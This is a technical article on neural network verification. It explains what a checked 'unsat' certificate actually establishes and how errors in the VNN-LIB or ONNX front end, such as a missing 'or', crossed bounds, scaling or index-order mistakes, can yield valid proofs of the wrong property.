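# Does a checked proof certify the intended property? The steps from specification and network file to the verifier's query

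## What a checked proof establishes and what it takes for granted

Neural network verification applies formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically, to trained neural networks. Typical statements are that a small change to the pixels of an image leaves its label unchanged, or that a controller never gives a certain command in a certain situation. Testing can refute such a statement, but it covers only the inputs tried. A verifier analyzes a whole region of inputs at once and returns one result for all of them.

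Verifiers are large programs that do a lot of rounded arithmetic, and researchers have found errors in them. Since 2022, some verifiers have therefore produced a certificate with their verdicts, a record that a much smaller program, the checker, can use to confirm the result without repeating the search. The checker confirms that one particular set of constraints has no solution. Whether this establishes the property the engineers intended depends on every step before the constraints reached the solver, the part of the verifier that does the search.

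### A network, a property and a search

Most work on certificates concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network is a function f that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers, layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and adds a constant to each sum. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, after which f is a fixed mathematical function.

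Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, work through a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a row and one output:

```
z₁ = x₁ − x₂      h₁ = ReLU(z₁)
z₂ = −2·h₁        h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
y  = h₂
```

The network has no purpose in their paper, so suppose it controls a valve. The first input is a pressure in hundreds of kilopascals, the second is a temperature in tens of degrees Celsius, and the output is how far the valve opens, from 0 (shut) to 1. The valve vibrates when it is between a quarter and half open, and the engineers want to keep it out of that range while the pressure is between 200 and 300 kilopascals and the temperature is between −10 and 10 degrees. In this network, h₁ is never negative, so z₂ is never positive, and y is therefore always 0. The valve stays shut, which meets the requirement. A valve that never opens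 is useless, but a property this obviously true makes the steps for verifying it easier to follow.

Properties of this kind have the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". The precondition P defines a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q defines the requirement on the output. For the valve, P(x) is 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and Q(y) is y < 0.25 or y > 0.5. The field's oldest benchmark, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, also uses properties of this form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, cite its Property 3, under which the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For robustness, P keeps x within a small distance ε of a given image, and Q keeps the output within δ of the output for that image.

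To check a "for all" statement, a verifier searches for a violation, an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x)). The property holds exactly when no such x exists. The conditions on x form a system of constraints, called the query, and good algorithms exist for solving such systems. For the valve, the query is to find x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1] such that y lies in [0.25, 0.5]. If the query has a solution, it is satisfiable, and the solution is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

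### The two verdicts

A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the network on it. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, do this routinely. In 2026 they ran each submitted input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing network files, and compared the result with the specification (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output satisfied its constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer no longer counted against a rival that had found no counterexample. Some borderline cases remain unsettled because the reference run also rounds its numbers.

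An "unsat" result includes no input that could be run through the network to check it. A verifier that skipped part of the region because of a bug outputs the same "unsat" as one that searched all of it. When two tools in VNN-COMP disagree, the tool that claims a violation therefore has to prove it. A tool that reports the property proven gets ten points, or loses 150 if a competitor produces a valid counterexample.

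Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even when P and Q are simple intervals, which explains why "unsat" is harder to certify than "sat". In an NP problem, every "yes" has a short proof, which here is the counterexample itself. If every "no" also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is an open question. A certificate for "unsat" can therefore be very long, and it needs a more elaborate construction than a single input.

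### The two files that make up a query

A verifier commonly receives its query as two files. One holds the network in the Open Neural Network Exchange format, ONNX. According to the specification that ONNX publishes, the file contains a model, which consists of some metadata, the version number of the operator set ("opset") that the model relies on, and a graph. The graph is a list of nodes, each of which applies one operator, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, to named values. The weights sit beside the nodes as stored arrays, which the specification calls initializers, and the inputs and outputs have names, types and shapes. The specification treats a model for inference as a stateless function, so the same input should always give the same output (random operators aside). On disk all this is binary. Written out as text, the valve network would look roughly like this:

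```
opset 17
input   X : float, shape [1,2]
weights W1 = [[1],[-1]]   W2 = [[-2]]   W3 = [[1]]
Z1 = MatMul(X, W1)        H1 = Relu(Z1)
Z2 = MatMul(H1, W2)       H2 = Relu(Z2)
Y  = MatMul(H2, W3)
output  Y : float, shape [1,1]
```

The other file holds the constraints on inputs and outputs. Its usual format is VNN-LIB, which Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, presented as a common standard for the field. Version 1.0 borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose constraint solvers. For the valve:

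```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

; pressure and temperature, on the network's scale
(assert (>= X_0 2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 3.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; the forbidden range of openings
(assert (>= Y_0 0.25))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.5))
```

The VNN-LIB text does not describe the network. Its only link to the ONNX file is a naming convention, under which variables that begin with X are elements of the input and variables that begin with Y are elements of the output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with SMT-LIB, where a query contains the whole problem. Pairing the same VNN-LIB text with a different ONNX file therefore produces a different query.

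The last two assertions also describe the openings that the engineers do *not* want. VNN-LIB 1.0 can express only "find values such that", so whoever writes the file has to negate the property first, and VNN-COMP treats every specification as the definition of a counterexample. This convention is easy to misread. *TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post about a library that loads these files, gives a small example asserting that Y_0 is at least Y_1 and explains the assertion as a requirement on the network for all inputs in the region. Under the competition's convention, a verifier given that file would look for an input where Y_0 is at least Y_1 and would report success if there were none.

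### What a certificate contains

The verifier turns the two files into linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of ReLU constraints. For the valve, the equations are x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0, −2h₁ − z₂ = 0 and h₂ − y = 0, and the ReLU constraints link h₁ to z₁ and h₂ to z₂. Linear equations with bounds are easy to solve, but the ReLUs make the problem hard. The solver handles them by splitting cases. For the first neuron, either z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁ (the neuron is active), or z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0 (it is inactive). The ReLU is linear within each case. If every case is impossible, the query has no solution.

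The certificate records this search as a tree. Branches are case splits, and each leaf holds a list of weights proving that its case is impossible. Every equation has zero on its right side, so any weighted sum of the left sides must also equal zero. If some weights make this sum negative for all values within the bounds, the case has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever the linear system has no solution, and the solver can collect them while it works.

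The tree that Isac and colleagues give for the toy network has three leaves:

- Neuron 1 inactive, so z₁ ≤ 0. The first equation times −1 is −x₁ + x₂ + z₁ = 0, and the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
- Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive. Then h₂ = 0, but y = h₂ and y must be at least 0.25.
- Both neurons active, so z₂ ≥ 0. A weighted sum of the equations gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0, and the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

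A checker goes through the tree and confirms that the root's constraints are those of the query it received, that each split covers both phases of a ReLU in the query, and that the weights at each leaf give a negative maximum. Solvers also deduce tighter bounds from the ReLUs, for example that z is at most 5 if ReLU(z) is at most 5. The certificate lists these deductions as lemmas, and the checker compares them with a fixed set of permitted rules. Because the checker needs no search strategy or division, it is far shorter and more numerically stable than the solver.

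### From intention to checker

The valve property passes through eight steps on its way from the engineers' heads to an accepted certificate.

| Step | The valve property at this step | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "It must not vibrate under normal conditions" | No |
| Written specification | For all pressures from 200 to 300 kPa and temperatures from −10 to 10 °C, the opening is outside 0.25 to 0.5 | No |
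| Compiled query text | The VNN-LIB file above, beside the ONNX file | No |
| Parsed query | Three equations, two ReLU constraints and a table of bounds in memory | No |
| Preprocessed query | The same system with tighter bounds and perhaps fewer variables | Not in Marabou's 2022 proof mode |
| Solver | Two case splits, verdict "unsat" | Yes |
| Certificate | A tree with three leaves | It is the evidence itself |
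| Checker | "Accepted" | No: someone must trust it or prove it correct |

Certificates thus replace the solver with the checker in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold and that nothing else checks. This is a good exchange because the checker is smaller. Everything in the upper rows remains in the base, and so does the network's path from training code through export to the ONNX file, which joins those rows at the parser.

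Preprocessing often involves real deduction. On the valve, plain interval arithmetic shows that z₁ lies between 1 and 4, hence z₂ between −8 and −2, hence h₂ = 0, which makes the query unsatisfiable before any search begins. Isac and colleagues, who built their proof mode into the established verifier Marabou, report that its preprocessor runs before proof production starts and that their method does not support it. Whatever the preprocessor deduces therefore enters the certificate as an unproved assumption. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the later arrangement, in which the tool reads the ONNX file into a query, builds the proof tree as the solver runs, and starts its built-in checker when the verdict is "unsat". The paper does not describe the checker reading the ONNX or VNN-LIB file itself. An independent checker may not read them either. *A Certified Proof Checker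 for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents one that takes as input the proof tree and the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints that Marabou used to produce it.

### Two conditions

Write φ for the query that the checker receives. An accepted certificate establishes the intended property if two conditions hold.

**(i)** If the checker accepts a certificate for φ, then φ has no solution.

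**(ii)** Every violation of the intended property gives a solution of φ.

If the checker has accepted a certificate, then by (i) φ has no solution. By (ii), any failure of the property would give a solution of φ. So the property fails nowhere.

"Gives" here means that a violation in the real system yields values that satisfy φ. For example, at some pressure and temperature the real controller would leave the valve a third open. Converting that pressure and temperature to the network's scale and running the network produces seven values, x₁, x₂, z₁, h₁, z₂, h₂ and y. Condition (ii) requires these values to satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU constraint in φ. They can fail to do so if a unit conversion is wrong, if the file reader misplaces a weight, or if the controller's rounded arithmetic departs from the exact equations. If no step in the table between intention and checker loses a violation,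 the whole path loses none, but a single faulty step is enough to break the condition.

Condition (ii) allows φ to have solutions that are not real violations, so a query may be broader than the property requires. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a common case. An input that means "yes" or "no" reaches the network as 0.0 or 1.0, but the query allows any value from 0 to 1 to avoid a case distinction. Values such as 0.97 mean nothing, and the solver may return a counterexample that contains one, which someone then has to inspect and discard. But if the wider query has no solution, neither does the exact one.

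A query that is too narrow can make a false property appear proved, and it produces no counterexample to reveal the mistake. In the toy network example, Isac and colleagues also assume that z₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but on the stated inputs x₁ − x₂ is never less than 1. No run of the network satisfies the extra bound, so the query has no solution whatever the later layers compute. If the weight −2 were changed to +0.1, the network would map the input (3, 0) to 0.3, which is inside the forbidden range, yet a certificate for the narrowed query would still pass the check. The extra bound does no harm in the paper because the property is true and the proof tree never uses the bound. If a verifier's front end added such a bound by mistake, the resulting proof would be valid but would cover no inputs.

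The two conditions also differ in how much of each can be proved. Condition (i) is a statement about one small program. Isac and colleagues proposed treating their C++ checker as trusted code. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and obtained a machine-checked proof that valid weights at a leaf rule out any solution of that leaf's linear system. They also proved several facts about the case splits and lemmas, but left a proof of the entire checker to future work. Condition (ii) starts from what the engineers intended, which is not a mathematical object, so a proof can start no earlier than the written specification. A person has to read the specification and judge whether it matches what the engineers meant.

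### Four views on where trust should end

The first view is that certificates should cover the solver's reasoning, where the complexity and the rounding errors are, and that the query can be taken as given. The second is that people should write the property once, in the units they think in, and let a compiler produce the query for every tool. The third is that the query format needs a formal meaning before anyone can prove a compiler, solver or checker correct against it. Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 is meant to provide that meaning. The fourth view is that the network itself should be defined inside a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs that a small kernel checks. The property and the network are then stated in one language, and the proof is about the network as defined there.

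## How a wrong encoding gives a valid proof of the wrong statement

An encoding error is a mistake in the front end, the steps before the solver, that makes the query differ from the one the property requires. Some errors make the query too broad, some make it too narrow, and many do both because they move the query to a different set of inputs.

A query that is too broad can produce a false alarm, a counterexample that doesn't actually violate the intended property. Running the network on the counterexample usually exposes the mistake, and nobody ends up trusting an unsafe network. A query that is too narrow can leave out real violations. If it still includes one and the verifier finds it, the verdict is correct. If it leaves out every violation, the verifier reports the property as verified, and the checker accepts the certificate because the proof itself contains no error. The same mistake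 can therefore go unnoticed on many networks with plenty of violations and then give a false "verified" on a network with only a few.

Replay can check a counterexample against the VNN-LIB file or against the written specification. VNN-COMP uses the file, which catches mistakes the verifier makes after reading it. If the file itself is wrong, the counterexample still satisfies it and passes the check. A full replay converts the input back into the units of the written specification and checks the output against that specification.

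### A missing "or"

Take the network y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the property −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. The property is false, since the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. It consists of two requirements joined by "and", so its negation has two alternatives joined by "or": y is below −0.5 or above 0.5. An engineer who negates the two requirements one at a time and leaves each on its own line gets the second version here:

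```
; correct
(assert (or (<= Y_0 -0.5) (>= Y_0 0.5)))

; wrong
(assert (<= Y_0 -0.5))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))
```

(Both versions include the boundary values −0.5 and 0.5, which the property allows. That makes the correct query very slightly too broad, which is harmless.)

In the semantics that Roy and colleagues give for VNN-LIB 2.0, separate assertions are joined by "and", so a query is satisfiable only if a single choice of inputs makes them all true. The SMT-LIB reference document (2026) has the same rule for its satisfiability command. The wrong file therefore requires an output that is both at most −0.5 and at least 0.5, which is impossible.

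The certificate is short. Farkas' lemma allows weights on the bounds as well as on the equations, and here a weight of 1 on each bound of y is enough:

```
 y ≤ −0.5
−y ≤ −0.5
----------
 0 ≤ −1
```

The proof tree has one leaf and no case splits, and every network equation has weight zero, so the certificate doesn't depend on the network. With the same VNN-LIB file, it would be valid for any other network with one output, including one that always outputs 7. A checker that accepts it is working correctly, because the query it received has no solution.

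### Vacuous queries

An empty input region can also give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a network receives a temperature T as x = (100 − T)/100, and the property concerns temperatures from 20 to 80 degrees. The formula reverses the order, so 20 degrees becomes 0.8 and 80 degrees becomes 0.2. A script that converts each limit but still uses the lower one as the lower bound and the upper one as the upper bound writes x ≥ 0.8 and x ≤ 0.2. Adding x ≤ 0.2 and −x ≤ −0.8 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.6, so no input satisfies the bounds and the property is verified for every network.

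If one input's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the whole input region is empty, however many other inputs there are. The error is also hard to spot by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property written in one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

Researchers in model checking, which tests models of hardware and software against specifications, have known about this problem for decades. Their standard example is the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, which a system satisfies if nobody ever sends a request. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994; the usual name today is vacuity. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip designs, restates the general definition that a system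 satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and part of it has no effect on whether it holds. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* notes that vacuous success is likely to indicate a problem in the model or in the stated behaviour. Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a successful run, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

The idea carries over to network queries as two deletions:

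- Delete the output constraints. What is left describes the runs of the network on the input region, so it should have a solution. If it has none, either the region is empty or some other constraint excludes every run, as the extra bound on z₁ does in the toy network of Isac and colleagues.
- Restore the output constraints and delete the network's equations and ReLU constraints, so that y can take any value. This should also have a solution. If it has none, the verdict would have been the same for every network.

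Both tests take little compute. The first, which catches the crossed bounds, only requires running the network on one input from the region and checking that the resulting values satisfy the remaining constraints. The second, which catches the missing "or", usually involves only a few linear constraints.

A general-purpose SMT-LIB solver can also return an "unsat core", a list of labelled assertions that, together with any unlabelled ones, contradict each other. If every constraint is labelled and the core contains only the two bounds on y, those bounds contradict each other whatever the network computes. VNN-LIB keeps the network in a separate file, so a verifier would have to label the network's equations itself.

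A failed second test does not prove an error, so someone has to judge each case. The property "y is at most 0.5 or at least 0.4" is true of every number, so even a faithful query for it has no solution without the network. Queries that cover almost no inputs also pass the tests. In the sample VNN-LIB 1.0 query that Roy and colleagues print, the inputs have lower and upper bounds of 0.0, probably as placeholders, so "unsat" would cover only the all-zero input.

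### A property left un-negated

VNN-LIB 2.0 has "and", "or" and comparisons but no "not", so whoever writes the file must carry the negation through to each comparison. In a remark on polymorphic types, the SMT-LIB reference also advises special care when testing "p implies q" by asserting p and the negation of q, to make sure the asserted formula matches the intent.

If the writer forgets to negate the property, the query in the example above describes an input with −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. The verifier returns the input (0, 0), which gives y = 0, as a counterexample. Replay against the VNN-LIB file confirms it, because 0 lies in the range the file describes. Only a full replay shows that the property allows an output of 0.

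The solutions to this query are the inputs where the network satisfies the property, so the query is both too broad and too narrow. It has no solution only if the network violates the property everywhere in the region. The verifier would therefore report a network with constant output 1 as verified, while any network that satisfies the property at even one input can trigger a false alarm. In practice, these false alarms make the mistake easy to notice.

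Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with a network for adaptive cruise control, and their example could easily lead to a wrong encoding in two ways. Their formula lists the three input ranges together with the safe range of accelerations, −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1. If an engineer copied it into a file unchanged, the verifier would look for a safe output instead of an unsafe one. Their explanation of the formula also gives a different safe range, −1 to 3. If the formula is right and an engineer encodes the explanation, the verifier will miss violations between 1 and 3, where the car accelerates too hard, and report false alarms between −3 and −1.

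### The wrong region

Scaling errors leave a non-empty region that differs from the intended one. Consider a cooling fan whose speed is y = ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is the temperature in degrees divided by 100. To limit noise, the speed must stay below 0.1 between 20 and 80 degrees. This property is false, because the speed reaches 0.1 at 60 degrees and rises to 0.3 at 80 degrees. The correct query has 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.8 and y ≥ 0.1.

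If two programs in the chain each divide by 100, the bounds become 0.002 and 0.008, and x − 0.5 is at most −0.492. The proof tree has two leaves. The neuron cannot be active because x − 0.5 is negative, and it cannot be inactive because y would then be 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.1. Both vacuity tests pass, because the region contains points and the proof depends on the network. The proof is correct, but it covers temperatures between 0.2 and 0.8 degrees instead of 20 to 80.

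If nobody divides the bounds by 100, they remain 20 and 80, which on the network's scale mean 2,000 and 8,000 degrees. The verifier finds x = 20 with y = 19.5 and returns it as a violation of the noise limit. A full replay exposes this false alarm at once, since 2,000 degrees is far outside the intended range. The same omission is dangerous for the opposite requirement, that the fan should always run faster than 0.1 to keep the equipment cool. The query now has y ≤ 0.1, but y is at least 19.5 on the wrong region, so there is no solution and the verifier reports success, even though the fan stands still at 20 degrees.

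These mistakes are easy to make because some ONNX files include the division as their first operation and others expect inputs that are already scaled, while the VNN-LIB text calls the input X_0 in both cases. Published networks also come in several versions. In its example with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, MathWorks must convert a network to the normalisation used by VNN-COMP before the chosen solver options fit. It uses one function to convert the weights and another to convert the input bounds. Calling only one would leave the network and bounds on different scales.

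An ordinary input can expose such an error even when there is no counterexample. The controller's code converts 50 degrees to 0.5, which lies outside the bounds of 0.002 and 0.008. This comparison requires the bounds the solver received and the conversion code from the real system, not from the script that may contain the error.

### The wrong order

Networks often take a grid of numbers, while VNN-LIB 1.0 also allows a single running number for each input. For a grid with two rows and three columns, there are two common ways to count, starting from zero:

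| Row, column | 0,0 | 0,1 | 0,2 | 1,0 | 1,1 | 1,2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-major: 3 × row + column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Column-major: row + 2 × column | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Demarchi and colleagues specify row-major order, but their formula multiplies the first index by 1 and the second by the number of rows, which gives column-major order. A programmer who follows the text and one who follows the formula could write incompatible file readers.

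Suppose the top row holds values between 0 and 0.1 and the bottom row values between 0.9 and 1. A file in row-major order gives the low range to X_0, X_1 and X_2 and the high range to the rest. A column-major reader assigns X_1 to the first element of the bottom row, so that element gets the low range. Suppose also that the network's output y is the ReLU of that element minus the one above it, and that the property is y ≤ 0.5. The property fails everywhere on the true region, where y is at least 0.8, but the verifier proves it because y is at most 0.1 on the misread region.

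With a different network, the same misreading causes a false alarm. If the network subtracts the first element of the top row from the last and applies a ReLU, its true output is at most 0.1. The misreading assigns the high range to the last element, so the verifier returns a counterexample. Replaying the counterexample reveals the error only if the replay program uses the correct order. A program with the same faulty reader puts the numbers in the same wrong places and confirms the counterexample. If all inputs have the same bounds, the order does not change the input region, so a test on such a property cannot detect the fault.

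Verifiers also let users choose the order of dimensions. In NNV, a verifier that runs in MATLAB, users importing an ONNX file pass a code for this order, such as "BC" for batch and channels or "BCSS" for images, according to its user guide, *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*.

### Skipped assertions and rounded constants

Separate assertions are joined by "and", so deleting one can only add solutions. For example, we can add the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ to the earlier network, y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), and check the property y ≤ 0.5. The property holds because y is never positive under that condition. If the parser skips the condition, (1, 0) becomes a solution, and the verifier returns it. Replaying this input against the original specification shows that it violates x₁ ≤ x₂, which exposes the fault.

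Such an omission might come from the format a reader returns. NNV's reader, for example, returns a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and a set of linear constraints on the outputs. None of these can express a condition that compares two inputs, so a reader built this way must either reject a file that contains one or drop the condition.

Losing one alternative of an "or" has the opposite effect. Suppose x₂ is at most 0.2, so that y ranges from −0.2 to 1, and the property is still −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. If the reader keeps only "y is at most −0.5", the query has no solution, even though (1, 0) violates the property.

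Rounding constants can cause a smaller version of the problem. Most decimal fractions have no exact binary equivalent, so the program that reads them has to round. Let y = ReLU(10x) for x between 0 and 0.7, with the property y < 7. The property fails only at x = 0.7. The 32-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.7 is about 0.699999988. With that as the upper bound, y never reaches 7, and even a checker with exact arithmetic accepts the proof. Rounding the bound up to the next 32-bit number, about 0.700000048, would have kept the violation and added only a tiny range of extra inputs. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down is safe because any error then makes the query broader.

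The gap is larger when a script prints bounds to two decimals, which turns a lower bound of 2/3 into 0.67 and excludes every input between the two.

### The wrong function

A mistake in reading the network file changes the function that the query describes. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a slope instead of replacing them with zero, and the ONNX file stores the slope as an attribute of the node. Suppose a network is a single Leaky ReLU with slope 0.5, but the parser ignores the attribute and uses 0.01. For inputs between −1 and 1, the real output falls as low as −0.5, while the output in the query never falls below −0.01. The verifier therefore proves y ≥ −0.1, which is false for the real network. If the file gave 0.01 and the parser used 0.5, the verifier would return a counterexample such as x = −1. Running the real network on that input would give −0.01, which satisfies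 the property, exposing the error.

Other attributes affect the shape of the result, and mistakes with them tend to cause a visible failure. The operator Flatten turns an array into a two-dimensional table. According to ONNX's *Flatten* page, the attribute "axis" defaults to 1 if the file omits it, so an array of shape 2×3×4 becomes a 2×12 table. A reader that assumed 0 would produce a 1×24 table, and the next matrix multiplication would normally fail. Versions 1 and 9 of the operator allow only zero and positive values for the axis, but since version 11 it may also be negative, which means counting from the end.

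Adding arrays of different shapes, known as broadcasting, can give a wrong result without raising an error. In *TORCHLEAN*, their framework for defining neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) describe a network that produces a table of scores with one row per input and one column per class. A list of constants, one per class, must be added to each row. Adding it along the wrong axis can still give a plausible table.

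The danger is greatest when the two dimensions are equal. In an example with two inputs and two classes, the network should add 0 to each class 0 score and 1 to each class 1 score. Before the addition, the first input scores between 0.5 and 0.6 for class 0 and between 0 and 0.1 for class 1. The property is that class 0 wins for this input. Correct addition raises the class 1 score to at least 1.0, so class 0 always loses. If the constants are instead added along the wrong axis, both of the first input's scores get 0, so class 0 wins and the verifier proves the property. George and colleagues write that a certificate for the wrong axis or padding "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

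### What a type checker can see

A type checker examines a file before any solver runs. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced free libraries for C++, Python, Julia and Agda that parse and type-check queries. Under the rules of Roy and colleagues, a query declares the shape and number type of each input and output, and the network must match the declaration. Each reference to an element needs the right number of indices, and each index must lie within the declared size. The file identifies an element by its position, such as X[1,0], rather than by a running number, so the text no longer depends on a choice between row-major and column-major numbering.

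A checker can still miss a swapped row and column. If X[1,2] is mistakenly written as X[2,1], the checker reports an error for a 2×3 input, which has no third row, but accepts it for a 3×3 input. The rules also forbid comparisons without a variable, so the checker rejects the impossible assertion that 1.0 is at most 0.0. However, it accepts "X is at least 0.8" followed by "X is at most 0.2", because each comparison is well formed. The rules don't cover units, so the checker can't distinguish degrees from scaled values.

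Shape types for the network itself, as in *TORCHLEAN*, make each broadcast explicit and reject any with incompatible shapes. But if both dimensions have size 2, one cannot tell from the sizes alone which axis the author meant.

| Error | Effect on the query | Does a full replay of a counterexample reveal it? | Could a type checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" written as two assertions | Too narrow: no solution for any network | No, there is no counterexample | No |
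| Property left un-negated | Both: the solutions are the inputs that meet the property | Yes, but replay against the VNN-LIB file does not | No |
| Lower bound above upper bound | Too narrow: no solution for any network | No, there is no counterexample | Not under VNN-LIB's rules; comparing the two numbers would |
| Scaling applied twice or omitted | Wrong region: false alarm or false "verified" | Only a false alarm, after conversion back to real units | Only with types that track units or scales |
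| Row-major and column-major confused | Wrong region, unless all inputs share the same bounds | Only a false alarm, if the replay program uses the right order | Partly: positions replace running numbers, and some swapped indices are out of range |
| Assertion skipped by the reader | Too broad | Yes | No, the file is correct |
| Alternative of an "or" skipped by the reader | Too narrow | No | No, the file is correct |
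| Constant rounded inward | Too narrow by a small margin | No | No |
| Operator attribute or default misread | Wrong function: false alarm or false "verified" | Only a false alarm | Only if the shape changes |
| Wrong broadcast axis | Wrong function: false alarm or false "verified" | Only a false alarm | Only if the sizes differ |

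## First view: certify the solver's reasoning and accept the query as given

Every error in the table above happens outside the solver. People who build proof-producing verifiers still start with the solver, and they have a strong case for doing so.

### Why start with the solver

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, list programming bugs and rounding errors as separate threats to a verifier and warn that someone could exploit them to get a wrong verdict. Rounding is hard to avoid because exact arithmetic would be too slow on large networks. Either kind of error may affect only one branch of a very large search, so tests can easily miss it.

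The thorough remedy would be to prove the solver correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Developers of general-purpose SMT solvers faced the same difficulty and used certificates instead. As far as Desmartin and colleagues know, nobody has verified an SMT solver in a proof assistant. With certificates, developers can also keep optimising the solver without changing the checker.

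Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer reason in the same way in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which presents NeuralSAT, a verifier modelled on SMT solvers. When its guesses about which neurons are active lead to a contradiction, NeuralSAT identifies the guesses responsible. The authors point out that this analysis already contains the material for an "unsat" proof, so extracting a certificate should take little extra work. They also adapt existing correctness proofs to their algorithm, but the program that implements it could still contain bugs.

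*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes the same position, with untrusted solvers and small certificates made of exact fractions. It shows that if a system of linear constraints in d dimensions is contradictory, some certificate of the contradiction uses at most d + 1 of the constraints, however many there are.

The front end looks easy by comparison. A file reader visits each operator once, without searching, and does the same thing every time. Everyone who uses the tool runs the same code. If the file reader put a weight matrix in the wrong place, most networks would behave so oddly that somebody would notice. A researcher with limited time could reasonably decide to certify the solver and test the rest.

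### What Marabou's checker receives

Desmartin and colleagues work through an example with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output y is twice the second minus the first. The forbidden outputs are those from 4 to 5. Marabou turns this into the following query, in which f stands for a neuron's output and z for the sum that goes into its ReLU:

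```
equations   2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0        f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
            x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0         f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0
            2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0

ReLUs       f₁ = ReLU(z₁)            f₂ = ReLU(z₂)

bounds from the property
            0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1    0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1    4 ≤ y ≤ 5

bounds that Marabou computes
            0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 3    0 ≤ f₁ ≤ 3    0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 3
           −1 ≤ z₂ ≤ 1    0 ≤ f₂ ≤ 1    0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2
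```

The variables a₁ and a₂ each hold the difference between a neuron's output and its sum. With them, a case split takes little computation, because the solver only changes bounds and never adds an equation. "Neuron 2 is active" becomes a₂ = 0, and "neuron 2 is inactive" becomes f₂ = 0.

The query is a tuple ⟨A, u, l, C⟩, where A is the matrix of equation coefficients, u and l are the upper and lower bounds, and C is the list of ReLU constraints. Marabou's certificate contains this tuple at its root, followed by the proof tree. The Imandra checker's main function, check_tree, takes the four parts of the tuple and the tree as its arguments. It does not open the ONNX file or the VNN-LIB file, so Marabou, whose verdict is being checked, supplies both the query and the proof.

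Each ReLU split in the tree must match a constraint in C, so a bug in the search can't add a new ReLU partway through. But the list C itself comes from Marabou, and the checker has nothing to compare it with.

Before this tuple exists, Marabou reads the files and computes the last group of bounds by propagating the input ranges forward through the network. The checker accepts these bounds as given, even though they were calculated. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues have an algorithm that traces each bound used in a proof back to the lemma that produced it. The trace ends at any bound that was in the query from the start, because no lemma produced it.

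In the example, these computed bounds are enough, without any case split, to show that the query is unsatisfiable. Since f₂ is at most 1, f₁ at least 0 and y at least 4, the left side of the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. The argument depends on the bound f₂ ≤ 1, which is correct here.

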